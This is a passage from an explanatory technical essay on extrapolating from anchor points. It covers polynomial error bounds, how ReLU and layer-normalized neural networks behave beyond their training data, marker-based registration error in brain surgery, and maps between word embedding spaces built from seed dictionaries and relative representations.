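The full bound has two more factors, one that varies slowly with ε and one that grows as x approaches the end of the range. The exponent α is 1 at x = 1, where the error is about as large as the measurement error. It falls to 0 where the ellipse ends, and better measurements no longer help there.

For the function 1/(1 + x²), ρ is 1 + √2 and the range ends at √2, or about 1.414. With Q = 1 and without the two extra factors, the errors are:

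| x | α(x) | Error if ε = 10⁻⁶ | Error if ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.00014 | 0.0000016 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.0023 |
| 1.4 | 0.016 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

At 1.2, a tenth of the interval's length beyond its end, the error is already about 17,000 times the measurement error. Measuring a thousand times more accurately reduces the error at 1.2 by a factor of about 8 and hardly changes the error at 1.4. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth at 1.414, where its value is 1/3. It becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers i and −i, which limits the size of the ellipse, but knowing only ρ does not rule out another function that becomes infinite at 1.414.

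Demanet and Townsend reach this accuracy by fitting a polynomial of low degree, because higher degrees amplify the errors in the samples. For ε = 10⁻⁶ in the example, the formula gives degree 15 for about a thousand samples. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better. There is a function g that stays below ε between −1 and 1 and grows beyond 1 at the same rate as the error bound, so f and f + g cannot be told apart from samples with errors of size ε. Once there are enough samples, taking more does not help against worst-case errors like these, although averaging over more samples does reduce errors that are random and independent.

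### What trained networks do far from their data

A neural network has no stated slope limit or kernel, but its design and training still restrict how it behaves far from the anchors. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, so its output along any ray from the origin eventually follows a straight line. For very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, they proved that the slope along a ray approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for over 99% of the variation in the predictions almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

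These networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions that they had fitted well. They could extrapolate linear functions, but only when the training data lay in every direction from the origin. If one input was constant in training, or some inputs were always positive, the error outside the training range was much larger. Xu and colleagues prove that the network can succeed with 2d points in d dimensions, a pair on opposite sides of the origin along each axis, whereas ordinary linear regression needs only d independent points. The network needs points on both sides because its slope may change at the origin, and positive points alone cannot distinguish x from |x|.

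Xu and colleagues considered test points much further from the origin than the training data. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) considers the reverse case, with the training data very far from the origin and the test point close to it, and finds that a wide ReLU network then extrapolates quadratically. Extrapolation therefore depends on where zero lies, so even converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin could change it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against applying the result to other kinds of network unit. A network of GELU units, which are smooth relatives of ReLU, diverged on both sides when measured, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side and becomes linear on the other.

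Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study layer normalization, a common component that rescales the numbers inside a layer to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They use a known result that the predictions of a trained network of infinite width, averaged over random starting weights, equal the mean of a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on the network's design. Without layer normalization, the kernel of a ReLU network grows with the size of the input, and some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. A single normalized layer anywhere in the network keeps the kernel bounded, so the average prediction stays bounded for every training set.

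The guarantee depends on training as well as design. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalization can have weights that fit the data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs. The map class still contains such maps, but gradient descent from random starting weights does not, on average, produce them.

The bound was useful on measured proteins. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural measurement from nine chemical and physical features, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and tested them on larger ones. On small proteins, networks with and without layer normalization explained about the same share of the variation (R² of about 0.60 and 0.58, respectively). On large ones, R² was 0.50 with normalization and 0.31 without it. They also fitted networks to points from a straight line, a parabola and a sine wave.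 Outside the data, the networks with normalization soon levelled off, while those without it continued in a straight line, which was correct for the points from the straight line. The researchers say that a stable extrapolation need not be correct.

Networks that process images or text often level off too, and tend towards a predictable value. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compare a network's output with the constant output that would minimize training error. For a classifier, this constant is the frequency of each class in the training data. They used eight datasets and three ways of measuring training error, and their test inputs included blurred photographs, sketches and reviews by unfamiliar customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The more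 easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant.

Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers. The output then depends mostly on the fixed numbers that each layer adds, and these add up to roughly the best constant prediction.

This does not contradict Xu and colleagues, who moved inputs outward along a ray to larger and larger values. A blurred photograph is unfamiliar, but its pixel values stay within the usual range. Ziomek and colleagues add that in very high dimensions, a ReLU network's kernel is nearly constant until inputs become large.

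A drift towards a constant can make a system more cautious if its designers choose the constant well. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best constant predictions are −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining, so the system declined more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, which has no reason to decline in training, never did.

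The pattern also has exceptions. When images of digits were deliberately altered to mislead the network, its predictions moved away from the constant, even though the images were less like the training data. This is a warning for anyone who searches for inputs with high scores. Similarly, a network trained to estimate age gave higher ages when speckled noise was added to photographs of faces, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles.

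These results describe how a network behaves far from the anchors, but whether that behavior is correct depends on the function it was supposed to learn. A network can also be right about some unfamiliar inputs and wrong about others that look about as different from its training data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits recognized printed examples of 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher for printed digits that were more similar to the training digits under the network's own kernel. The test used only ten printed images of each digit, so the evidence is slight, but it suggests measuring distance by the similarities the network has learned.

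### Predicting from an anchor and a difference

A new input may be unlike any anchor, yet differ from one of them in much the same way that two anchors differ from each other. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a transductive method, meaning one that compares each new input with the training examples. Instead of predicting from x alone, the network predicts from an anchor x′ and the difference Δ = x − x′. It trains on pairs of anchors. For a new x, the method picks an anchor x′ for which Δ resembles a difference between two training inputs, so x′ and a similar Δ both occurred in training, though not together.

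New combinations are no easier than new inputs unless something connects them to the old ones. Suppose the only anchors are f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 2, and the question is f(2):

| | Anchor at 0 | Anchor at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference 0 | f(0) = 1 | f(1) = 2 |
| Difference 1 | f(1) = 2 | f(2) = ? |

If every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, the missing entry must be 2 × 2 / 1 = 4. This is correct if f(x) = 2ˣ. If f(x) = 1 + x, the missing entry is 3, and the table requires a sum of two such products. Netanyahu and colleagues use a sum of p products. One network computes one factor of each product from the difference, and another network computes the other factor from the anchor.

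They prove that the method works under three conditions:

- The training pairs cover every block of such a table except the last one, where differences and anchors that are each familiar meet for the first time.
- The true function really is a sum of p products of this kind.
- In the block where everything is familiar, the factors vary in all p independent ways. Otherwise the data would leave some of the products undetermined.

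If the training error is also small enough, the error on new combinations is at most κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) times the training error. Here κ describes how thinly the training pairs cover the table, M is the largest possible output, and σ is small when the factors barely vary in some direction. Since κ is at least 3 by definition, the multiple is at least 585 even when M = σ = 1, so the theorem's conditions are more useful than its numbers.

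In tests, the method extrapolated periodic functions accurately but did much worse on polynomials. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of periodic functions, which gives them a simple product form. This cannot fully explain the difference, because a polynomial of degree n in x′ + Δ is also a sum of n + 1 products. The third condition may be harder to meet for polynomials, or the networks may not learn the right factors.

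In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes an object to a target outside the training area, the new method's average final distance from the target was 0.02, compared with 0.258 for an ordinary network and 0.012 for the expert demonstrations. In an easier reaching task, a linear model did as well as the new method. Because no difference between training inputs can exceed the width of the training data, the method's predictions were accurate for about one such width beyond the data and then failed.

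### Inside or outside the convex hull

In high dimensions, almost no new input lies inside the convex hull of the data. One reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. The outer 1% of the radius holds 2% of the area of a disc but 63% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concluded that learning from high-dimensional data requires extrapolating outside the convex hull even when the training and test data come from the same source.

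The same paper's argument about surfaces also applies in two dimensions. Place 100 anchors evenly around a circle of radius 1. Any other point on the circle is outside their hull but within about 0.03 of an anchor, so a slope limit of 1 confines the function's value there to a range at most 0.06 wide. The centre is inside the hull but a full unit from every anchor, so the range there can be 2 wide, even though the hull test ranks the centre as better constrained.

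Data can have this problem even when they have few underlying degrees of freedom. Balestriero and colleagues tested points on a single curve that winds through many dimensions. The number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through. In their test on ImageNet photographs, 1% were inside the hull when they kept 30 of the classifier's numbers, 26% when they kept 20, and 90% when they kept 10. The classifier was the same each time, so these percentages cannot measure its reliability.

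Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the choice of space matters. He used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs them, to find a low-dimensional space underlying the activity of a classifier's last hidden layer. In that space, most test examples lay inside the hull of the training examples, and better classifiers had spaces with fewer dimensions. But compression can make points appear inside a hull when they lay outside it in the original space. Balestriero and colleagues had applied eight common methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and the resulting two-dimensional pictures did not preserve this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's method differs from those eight, so the objection is not decisive. He agrees with Balestriero and colleagues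 on the main point, that membership of the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

How far an input lies outside the hull is more informative than whether it lies outside. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds test images outside the hull even in a space of 64 features, but describes the extrapolation as limited. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) objects that the hull test gives only a yes or a no, and proposes a graded measure based on a network's learned features. Engineers who optimize a design with a learned function have used the hull to mark where they trust it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that this may be too cautious given the result of Balestriero and colleagues, and describes an enlarged hull as an alternative.

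Direction matters as well as distance. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes inputs that lie beyond the data but in the same line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space from inputs outside that space, and calls prediction for the second kind hyperpolation. Suppose a probe's reading also depends on humidity, but all thousand temperature anchors were taken at 50% humidity. A new measurement at 51% may be very close to one of them. But adding any multiple of (humidity − 50) to a fitted map does not change its value at any anchor, and because the added term is linear, even a restriction to linear maps does not exclude it.

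## Markers on a patient: a correct map whose error grows with distance

In some kinds of brain surgery, the surgeon uses a scan to find a hidden tumour. Before the scan, staff attach markers to the patient's head. In the operating room, the surgeon touches the same markers with a tracked pointer. Each marker then has a position in the scan and a position in the room, which makes it an anchor. Software fits a map from the scan to the room and uses it to show where the tumour is. Engineers call this process registration and the markers fiducials.

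The map class is known because a skull doesn't stretch or bend between the scan and the operation, so only a rotation and a shift can relate the two sets of positions. Three markers that are not on one line determine both. But nobody can locate a marker exactly, and small mistakes in the markers' positions cause errors that grow with distance from the markers, as happened when the temperature notebook had 22.2 instead of 22.

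Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, explains how the fit works. Let xᵢ be the position of marker i in the scan and yᵢ its position in the room. The software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimize

(1/N) Σ |Rxᵢ + t − yᵢ|²

where N is the number of markers. It moves the average position of each set of markers to the origin, finds the best rotation with a standard matrix decomposition, and then chooses the shift that makes the two averages coincide. The result is the most likely map if the errors are independent, normally distributed, and equally large at every marker and in every direction.

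The software must also exclude mirror images. If all the markers lie in one plane, reflecting the head in that plane leaves every marker where it was. A mirror-image map therefore fits the markers as well as the true one but misplaces everything outside the plane. If the markers lie nearly in a plane, errors in locating them can make the mirror image fit better than the true map. Some of the published algorithms that Fitzpatrick lists do not exclude mirror images.

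### Three errors and two formulas

Fitzpatrick's group at Vanderbilt University introduced names for three errors in the early 1990s, while it was developing a navigation system:

- Fiducial localization error (FLE) is the distance between a marker's measured position and its true one.
- Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the misfit that remains at the markers after fitting, as a root-mean-square distance.
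- Target registration error (TRE) is the distance between the place where the fitted map puts a target and the place where the target really is.

The surgeon needs to know the target registration error (TRE), but SciKit-Surgery's *Fiducial Registration Tutorial* explains that nobody can know it during an operation. The fiducial registration error (FRE) is easy to compute, and commercial systems often display it.

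Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, derived an approximate formula for the target error. MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a page of university course notes, gives it together with their formula for the misfit:

⟨FRE²⟩ = (1 − 2/N) ⟨FLE²⟩

⟨TRE²⟩ ≈ (⟨FLE²⟩/N) · [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

The angle brackets stand for an average over many registrations, each with fresh errors. The markers' three principal axes are perpendicular lines that pass through the markers' average position and follow the shape of the arrangement. Here d_k is the distance from the target to axis k, and f_k is the root-mean-square distance from the markers to the same axis.

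The factor 1 − 2/N is the average share of the squared error that remains as misfit. N markers have 3N coordinates, and the fit adjusts six numbers, three for the rotation and three for the shift, so on average it absorbs 6/(3N), or 2/N, of the squared error. The positions of the markers and the target don't affect this.

In the second formula, the 1 comes from the shift, whose error is the average of N marker errors. The other terms come from the rotation. A small error in the angle about an axis moves a target in proportion to the target's distance from that axis. Markers far from the axis determine the angle more accurately.

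Suppose that four markers are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron with edges of 100 mm, which makes every f_k 50 mm, and that the FLE is 1 mm. The expected misfit is √0.5, or about 0.71 mm, wherever the target is. At the centre of the markers every d_k is zero, so the target error is √(1/4) = 0.5 mm. At a target 150 mm from the centre along one principal axis, d_k is zero for that axis and 150 mm for the other two. The sum of the squared ratios is 9 + 9 = 18, a third of which is 6, and the target error is √(7/4), or about 1.32 mm. The table adds other distances, a tetrahedron twice as large, and an arrangement of eight markers with the same spread as the original four:

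| | Four markers, f_k = 50 mm | Four markers, f_k = 100 mm | Eight markers, f_k = 50 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit at the markers | 0.71 mm | 0.71 mm | 0.87 mm |
| Target error at the centre | 0.50 mm | 0.50 mm | 0.35 mm |
| Target error at 50 mm | 0.65 mm | 0.54 mm | 0.46 mm |
| Target error at 150 mm | 1.32 mm | 0.79 mm | 0.94 mm |
| Target error at 300 mm | 2.50 mm | 1.32 mm | 1.77 mm |

Doubling the number of markers increases the misfit but reduces the target error. Far from the original four markers, the target error grows by about 0.8 mm for every additional 100 mm of distance. Adding markers in the same region slows this growth, because every marker helps to determine the same six numbers. The range that a slope limit allows also widens in proportion to distance, but adding anchors in the same region does not slow that widening.

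These figures are root-mean-square values, so the error in a single operation can be larger. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* (2001) derives the distribution of these errors. Under the same assumptions, about one registration in ten misses the target at 150 mm by more than 2 mm.

Real markers and landmarks can also be harder to locate than in the example. *Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery* reports errors of 0.5–2.0 mm in the image and 1.6–3.0 mm on the patient, in a study of twelve brain surgery patients. The squares of the two errors add, so the combined FLE is roughly 1.7 to 3.6 mm. The target error is proportional to the FLE, so the example's 1.32 mm would become 2.2 to 4.8 mm.

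### A good fit at the markers does not mean a small error at the target

Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved that for a given system with a given level of normally distributed localization error, the target error is statistically independent of every measure of how well the markers fit. The result holds to first order, meaning for errors small enough that their squares hardly matter. Under these conditions, a smaller misfit than usual does not predict a smaller target error, although a surgeon would naturally expect it to.

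If the errors displace all four markers as if the head had turned by half a degree, the fitted map turns by half a degree too. The misfit is then zero, but a target 150 mm from the axis is off by 1.3 mm. If the errors instead push every marker slightly outward from the centre, no rotation or shift can reproduce them, so a misfit remains, but the fitted map and the target's position are correct. Any set of errors combines a part that the fit absorbs, which causes all of the target error, and a part that it leaves behind, which causes all of the misfit. With independent normal errors of equal size in every direction, the size of one part gives no information about the size of the other.

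Fitzpatrick also simulated 100,000 registrations without the first-order approximation, using four markers on top of the head, a target near the base of the skull, and an FLE of 1 mm. The correlation between misfit and target error was 0.004. In the 2009 paper, he advises surgeons to stop using marker fit to judge a patient's registration before surgery.

Eliminating the FLE from the two formulas gives ⟨TRE²⟩ as a multiple of ⟨FRE²⟩, but both are averages over many registrations, so one patient's misfit does not show whether that patient's registration happened to be accurate. The average misfit can be used to measure the equipment: an engineer registers a test object repeatedly, averages the squared misfit, and multiplies by N/(N − 2) to estimate the squared FLE. With four markers and an average squared misfit of 0.5 mm², the estimated FLE is 1 mm. The target-error formula then gives the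 expected error for any arrangement of markers.

The misfit at individual markers is even more misleading. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that registration is generally least accurate near the markers that fit best. A marker far from the others strongly influences the rotation, so the fit follows it closely, including its error. On average, the squared misfit at a marker and the squared error of the fitted map at that marker add up to the squared FLE, so one is large where the other is small.

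Some navigation systems highlight the marker with the largest misfit, which suggests that the surgeon should drop it. In simulations by Fitzpatrick, dropping it reduced the average misfit but increased the average target error. He says that nobody has proved this in general, but that every simulation has shown the same result. The marker that fits worst does not necessarily have the largest localization error, and dropping it leaves fewer markers to determine the map.

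### Other kinds of error

Localization errors are often less regular than the 2009 proof assumes. In *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration*, Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick (2010) allow the errors to vary in size between markers and directions. They show that misfit and target error are still independent to first order if the fit weights each marker ideally, according to its errors. In exact simulations, the correlation between the two stayed below 0.1.

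Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021), in *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*, built a teaching program in which users place markers on a simulated scan. They ran about 200 registrations with each of three kinds of error: equal in all directions, three times as large in one direction as in the others, and with a constant offset added to every marker. The target error was not significantly related to the misfit in any of the three tests, but it was significantly related to the value that the formula predicts. This supports the 2009 result less than it seems to, because the program drew a new level of localization error for each target. A high level tends to increase both the misfit and the target error, so one would expect some correlation. The plots for the first kind of error did show a slight rise, but 200 registrations with constantly changing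 markers may be too few to establish it.

Fitzpatrick suggests that people may believe in a correlation because they mix cases with different levels of error. When he plots each level alone, the points form a shapeless cloud, but when he plots four levels together, the clouds line up. His advice also has an exception when a surgeon doesn't know how accurately the system is locating markers that day, because a large misfit is then evidence that it is locating them badly. Fitzpatrick accepts that a misfit much larger than usual is a warning that a marker has moved or the equipment is broken. A misfit much smaller than usual means only that the system seems to be working.

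The constant offset is more dangerous because it doesn't show up in the misfit. A badly calibrated pointer, for example, can displace every marker by the same amount in the same direction, and the fitted shift absorbs this displacement entirely. In the tests by Thompson and colleagues, the offset raised the average target error while the misfit remained similar. The target-error formula doesn't include offsets either.

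Researchers disagree about how useful the formula is for real patients. West and Fitzpatrick (2000), in *Point-based rigid registration*, compared its predictions with errors measured in head images from 86 patients who had markers implanted in their skulls. The distributions of predicted and observed errors looked different, but the predictions still separated larger errors from smaller ones well. But Shamir and Joskowicz (2011), in *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants*, argue that for realistic classes of localization error, the actual target error is uncorrelated with both the formula's estimate and the misfit.

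Part of the disagreement may be about what the formula should predict. For a fixed target, fixed markers and a fixed FLE, it gives the same number every time, so it cannot predict how the error varies from one registration to the next. It can still show that a target deep in the head is riskier than one between the markers. *Visual display for surgical targeting* describes an attempt to use this in a navigation display, which draws the predicted error as 95% confidence ellipses around the instrument tip and the target.

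### Placing and checking the markers

Fitzpatrick and his colleagues turned the formula into four rules for surgeons, which his slides quote from a neurosurgeon's review: avoid placing markers in a line, use more of them, keep them far apart, and centre them on the target. Centring the markers on the target makes every d_k small, and spreading them out makes every f_k large. If the markers are in a line, f_k is zero for the axis along that line, and the predicted error is unlimited for any target off the line because the fit can't determine how far the head has turned about it. Thompson and colleagues note that such an arrangement can have a low misfit but an extreme target error.

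The markers can all lie in one plane. A square of markers with 100 mm sides has an f_k of 50 mm for two of its axes and about 71 mm for the third, so it does at least as well as the tetrahedron for every target.

Surgeons can't always follow these rules, because a tumour near the base of the skull is far from anywhere convenient to attach a marker. But they can leave a marker or landmark out of the fit and check whether the map puts it in the right place. The neurosurgery study did this 612 times in the laboratory, each time treating one landmark as the target and fitting the map to others. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over* describes a recent version for spinal surgery, with five markers for the fit and three other points for the test.

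A check of this kind does depend on the rotation and shift that the software found for this patient. But the check point has its own localization error, which adds to the discrepancy. In the tetrahedron example, the expected discrepancy is 1.12 mm for a check point at the centre and 1.66 mm for one at 150 mm. A good result at the centre is poor evidence about a target 150 mm away, because an error in the rotation hardly moves the centre. A check point about as far out as the target, and preferably near it, is better. If the surgeon uses the same miscalibrated pointer for the markers and the check, both can have the same offset, and the check will not reveal it.

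### When the form of the map is unknown

The formula depends on the head being rigid. MPHY0026's *Point-Based Registration* warns that the method is unsuitable for aligning things that change shape. Soft organs such as the liver can change shape, so even perfectly located markers on their surface would not determine where a point inside has moved.

Using a larger map class to allow for changes of shape can increase the error far from the markers. If the software may also stretch and shear the scan, the map has twelve adjustable numbers. Four markers supply exactly twelve coordinates, so the map fits them perfectly however badly someone located them. If the head is in fact rigid, the expected target error at 150 mm in the tetrahedron example rises from 1.32 mm to about 2.18 mm, while the misfit falls from 0.71 mm to zero. If the head did stretch or shear, the rigid map would have an error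 that extra markers could not remove.

A large misfit is also harder to interpret when the map class is in doubt. It may come from badly located anchors or from a map of the wrong form, and in the second case it can be a useful sign of errors elsewhere. The proof that misfit and target error are independent doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes that the true map is in the class. Checking points left out of the fit still works because it doesn't assume any form for the map, but the result then holds only for inputs like those points. A map between the word vectors of two languages has this problem, because nothing like a rigid skull guarantees that it is a rotation, or even linear.

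## Seed dictionaries and maps between embedding spaces

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or an image. Programs learn word embeddings from large amounts of text and give similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. A typical list has 300 numbers, so each word is a point in a 300-dimensional space. If one program learns from English text and another from German text, the axes of the two spaces don't correspond, and the numbers for "dog" and "Hund" may look unrelated.

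A seed dictionary is a list of word pairs that connects the spaces. Each pair is an anchor, made up of an English vector x and the German vector y that the map should give for it. Software can then look for the matrix M that minimizes

Σ |Mxᵢ − yᵢ|²

usually with a small penalty on large entries in M. To translate a word that isn't in the dictionary, the software multiplies its vector by M and looks for the German word whose vector points in the most similar direction. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

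Researchers usually assume that this map is linear for practical reasons, although nothing about language implies it. According to *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (Nakashole and Flauger, 2018), earlier researchers had found that linear maps translated much better than the neural networks they tried, and a linear map needs fewer word pairs. Many methods restrict the map further to be orthogonal, which limits it to rotations and reflections and leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. Finding the best orthogonal map is the same calculation as finding the rotation of a patient's head from markers, but word embeddings have nothing like the skull's rigidity to justify the restriction.

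### What a hundred word pairs leave open

Suppose an orthogonal map relates the two spaces exactly, and the dictionary has 100 correct pairs. If the English vectors are linearly independent, they span 100 of the 300 dimensions. Every linear map that fits the pairs gives the same result for any vector in that span. But any rotation or reflection within the 200 dimensions at right angles to the span fits the pairs equally well, just as markers in a line leave a patient's head free to rotate about that line.

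A rotation in 200 dimensions has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 adjustable numbers, and the dictionary determines none of them. If M can be any linear map, the freedom is larger still:

| Independent pairs | Free numbers, any linear map | Free numbers, orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,000 | 44,850 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 19,900 |
| 200 | 30,000 | 4,950 |
| 299 | 300 | 0, but a reflection remains |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

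*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes known correspondences as breaking the symmetry between arbitrary coordinate systems, but a hundred pairs break that symmetry only in the dimensions they span.

How much this matters depends on the new word. If its vector points in a random direction, on average a third of its squared length lies in the anchored dimensions. Every orthogonal map that fits the anchors gets that part right. A map picked at random from these turns the rest in a random direction, so the cosine between its output and the correct vector is about 0.33. A map that sends the unanchored part to zero does better, with a cosine of about 0.58, because it adds no wrong component. The penalty on large entries favours a map of this kind.

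Even a cosine of 0.33 may be enough to find the right word. Unrelated directions in 300 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.12 of zero, so the correct German word would stand out from unrelated words, but not from a near-synonym that differs from it only in the unanchored dimensions. A map fitted to too few anchors can therefore find the right topic but miss the right word. Real word vectors favour some directions over others, so a hundred common words probably cover more than a third of a typical word's vector, and a smaller share of an unusual word's.

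### Maps fitted around one word

Nakashole and Flauger tested whether a single linear map is right everywhere. They used English and German vectors from FastText, a public collection, and translations from Google. For each of seven English words, they defined a neighbourhood of all the words whose vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with that word's vector. They fitted a separate linear map to each neighbourhood and tested it on 500 words from the same neighbourhood. They also fitted one map to the training pairs from all seven. A translation counted as correct if the right German word was among the ten nearest to the mapped vector.

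They call the word at the centre of a neighbourhood its "anchor word", but the anchors that determine each map are the translated pairs around it, between 990 and 3,507 of them. The table gives the percentage of correct translations in each neighbourhood:

| Centre | Cosine with "multivitamins" | Map fitted around "multivitamins" | Map fitted to all seven | Map fitted locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
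| multivitamins | 1.00 | 68.2 | 58.3 | 68.2 |
| antibiotic | 0.60 | 67.3 | 61.1 | 72.7 |
| disease | 0.45 | 59.2 | 69.3 | 73.4 |
| blowflies | 0.33 | 28.4 | 71.4 | 73.2 |
| dinosaur | 0.24 | 14.7 | 63.2 | 77.1 |
| orchids | 0.19 | 19.3 | 73.7 | 78.0 |
| copenhagen | 0.11 | 31.2 | 38.5 | 67.4 |

The map fitted around "multivitamins" loses 9 points around "disease" and is nearly useless around "dinosaur". The score doesn't fall strictly with distance, since the map does about twice as well around "copenhagen", the furthest word, as around "dinosaur". When Nakashole and Flauger repeated the test with Portuguese and Swedish, the neighbourhoods around people's names had the lowest scores, which counts against the guess that names are easy because German and English often spell them alike. A map from English to Portuguese fitted around "clotting" scored 85.2% there and 3.6% around "gerardo".

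The "multivitamins" map had 3,415 training pairs, more than eleven times the number of dimensions. But the words around "multivitamins" all point in roughly the same direction, and they probably differ mainly in ways that matter for medicine and food. If they hardly vary in some other direction, small irregularities in their vectors can greatly change how the map acts in that direction. For the same reason, it is hard to determine a rotation about an axis from markers close to that axis.

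Nakashole and Flauger conclude that the true map is not linear. The shared map, fitted to all seven neighbourhoods, helps separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of anchor coverage. Around "dinosaur", this map, which is also linear, scores 48.5 points more than the "multivitamins" map, so most of the failure there came from the choice of anchors. The local map adds another 13.9 points, which no change of anchors had achieved with a single linear map. Around "copenhagen", better coverage adds only 7.3 points, while the local map adds 28.9. The evidence against linearity is therefore much stronger in some neighbourhoods than in others. In the Swedish test, the shared map even did slightly better than the local ones in three of the seven neighbourhoods.

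They also note that their maps have larger norms than an orthogonal map would. The norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries) is about 17 for an orthogonal map in 300 dimensions, and theirs ranged from 31 to 37. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rotation that also doubles every length has a norm of about 35.

### Rare forms of common words

A word can also be far from the dictionary because it is rare. In *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019) built 40 dictionaries in ten languages that include all inflected forms of each word. Three of the best methods of the time were considerably less accurate on the infrequent forms. According to *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation* (2020), the drop was severe even for rare forms of very common words.

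That paper's example is the Spanish *tosed*, an order to several people to cough. Many native speakers may never have seen it, but a translator who knows *toser*, "to cough", can translate it because the ending follows a regular rule. Lewis had this kind of extrapolation in mind when he said that straight rules of grammar carry meaning to unused sentences. A linear map has no such rule. It receives only a vector, and a vector learned from a few occurrences of *tosed* is probably in the wrong place, an error that better anchors would not correct.

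Czarnowska and colleagues improved accuracy by adding a simple constraint based on word forms to the training. *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation* recommends leaving inflection to a separate component, so the map only has to translate the word itself.

### Describing an item by its similarity to anchors

Current language models translate whole sentences without a seed dictionary, but researchers face the same problem when they connect the internal vectors of two neural networks. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022), Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues trained a small network several times on images of handwritten digits, changing only random factors such as the starting weights. Each copy arranged the digits in nearly the same pattern, but with a different rotation or reflection.

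They therefore propose describing each item x by its cosine with each of k anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ))

This list is the item's relative representation. Suppose one network places two anchors at 0° and 90° and a new digit at 30°. The digit's relative representation is (0.87, 0.50). If a second network rotates everything by 70°, all the coordinates change but the relative representation stays the same. A classifier trained on relative representations from one network can then work with the other without a fitted map. According to *Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024), the list stays the same if a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale affects the item and all the anchors together.

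Leftover rotations of the unanchored dimensions change none of the cosines, but only because the cosines contain no information about those dimensions. With 100 anchors in 300 dimensions, two items of equal length that differ only at right angles to all the anchors have the same relative representation, so no classifier using it can tell them apart.

Moschella and colleagues may have seen this effect in a test with four image networks. They trained a classifier on the relative representations from one network and applied it to those from another. On a 20-class task, classifiers trained on RexNet scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 with the other networks, while classifiers trained on the other three scored between 75 and 85. RexNet was the only network with more dimensions than there were anchors, which suggested to the researchers that the number of anchors matters. But RexNet also has a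 different design from the others, so the test doesn't show which difference lowered the scores.

### Anchors from outside the task

The anchors don't have to come from the data the classifier will work on. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable product reviews in English, then applied it to reviews in other languages, using a separate language network for each. For anchors, they used either English reviews paired with machine translations or matching sentences from Wikipedia, which have little in common with product reviews.

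| Language of the reviews | No anchors | Translated reviews as anchors | Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Random guessing would score about 50. Using anchors from Wikipedia instead of translated reviews lowered the score by 4 points in Spanish and 8 in French, but not in Japanese, where translation errors may have cancelled the reviews' advantage. Moschella and colleagues attribute the good results to the language networks, which had learned from many kinds of text and could handle both Wikipedia and reviews. A sentence about geography can therefore be a useful reference point for a review of a kettle.

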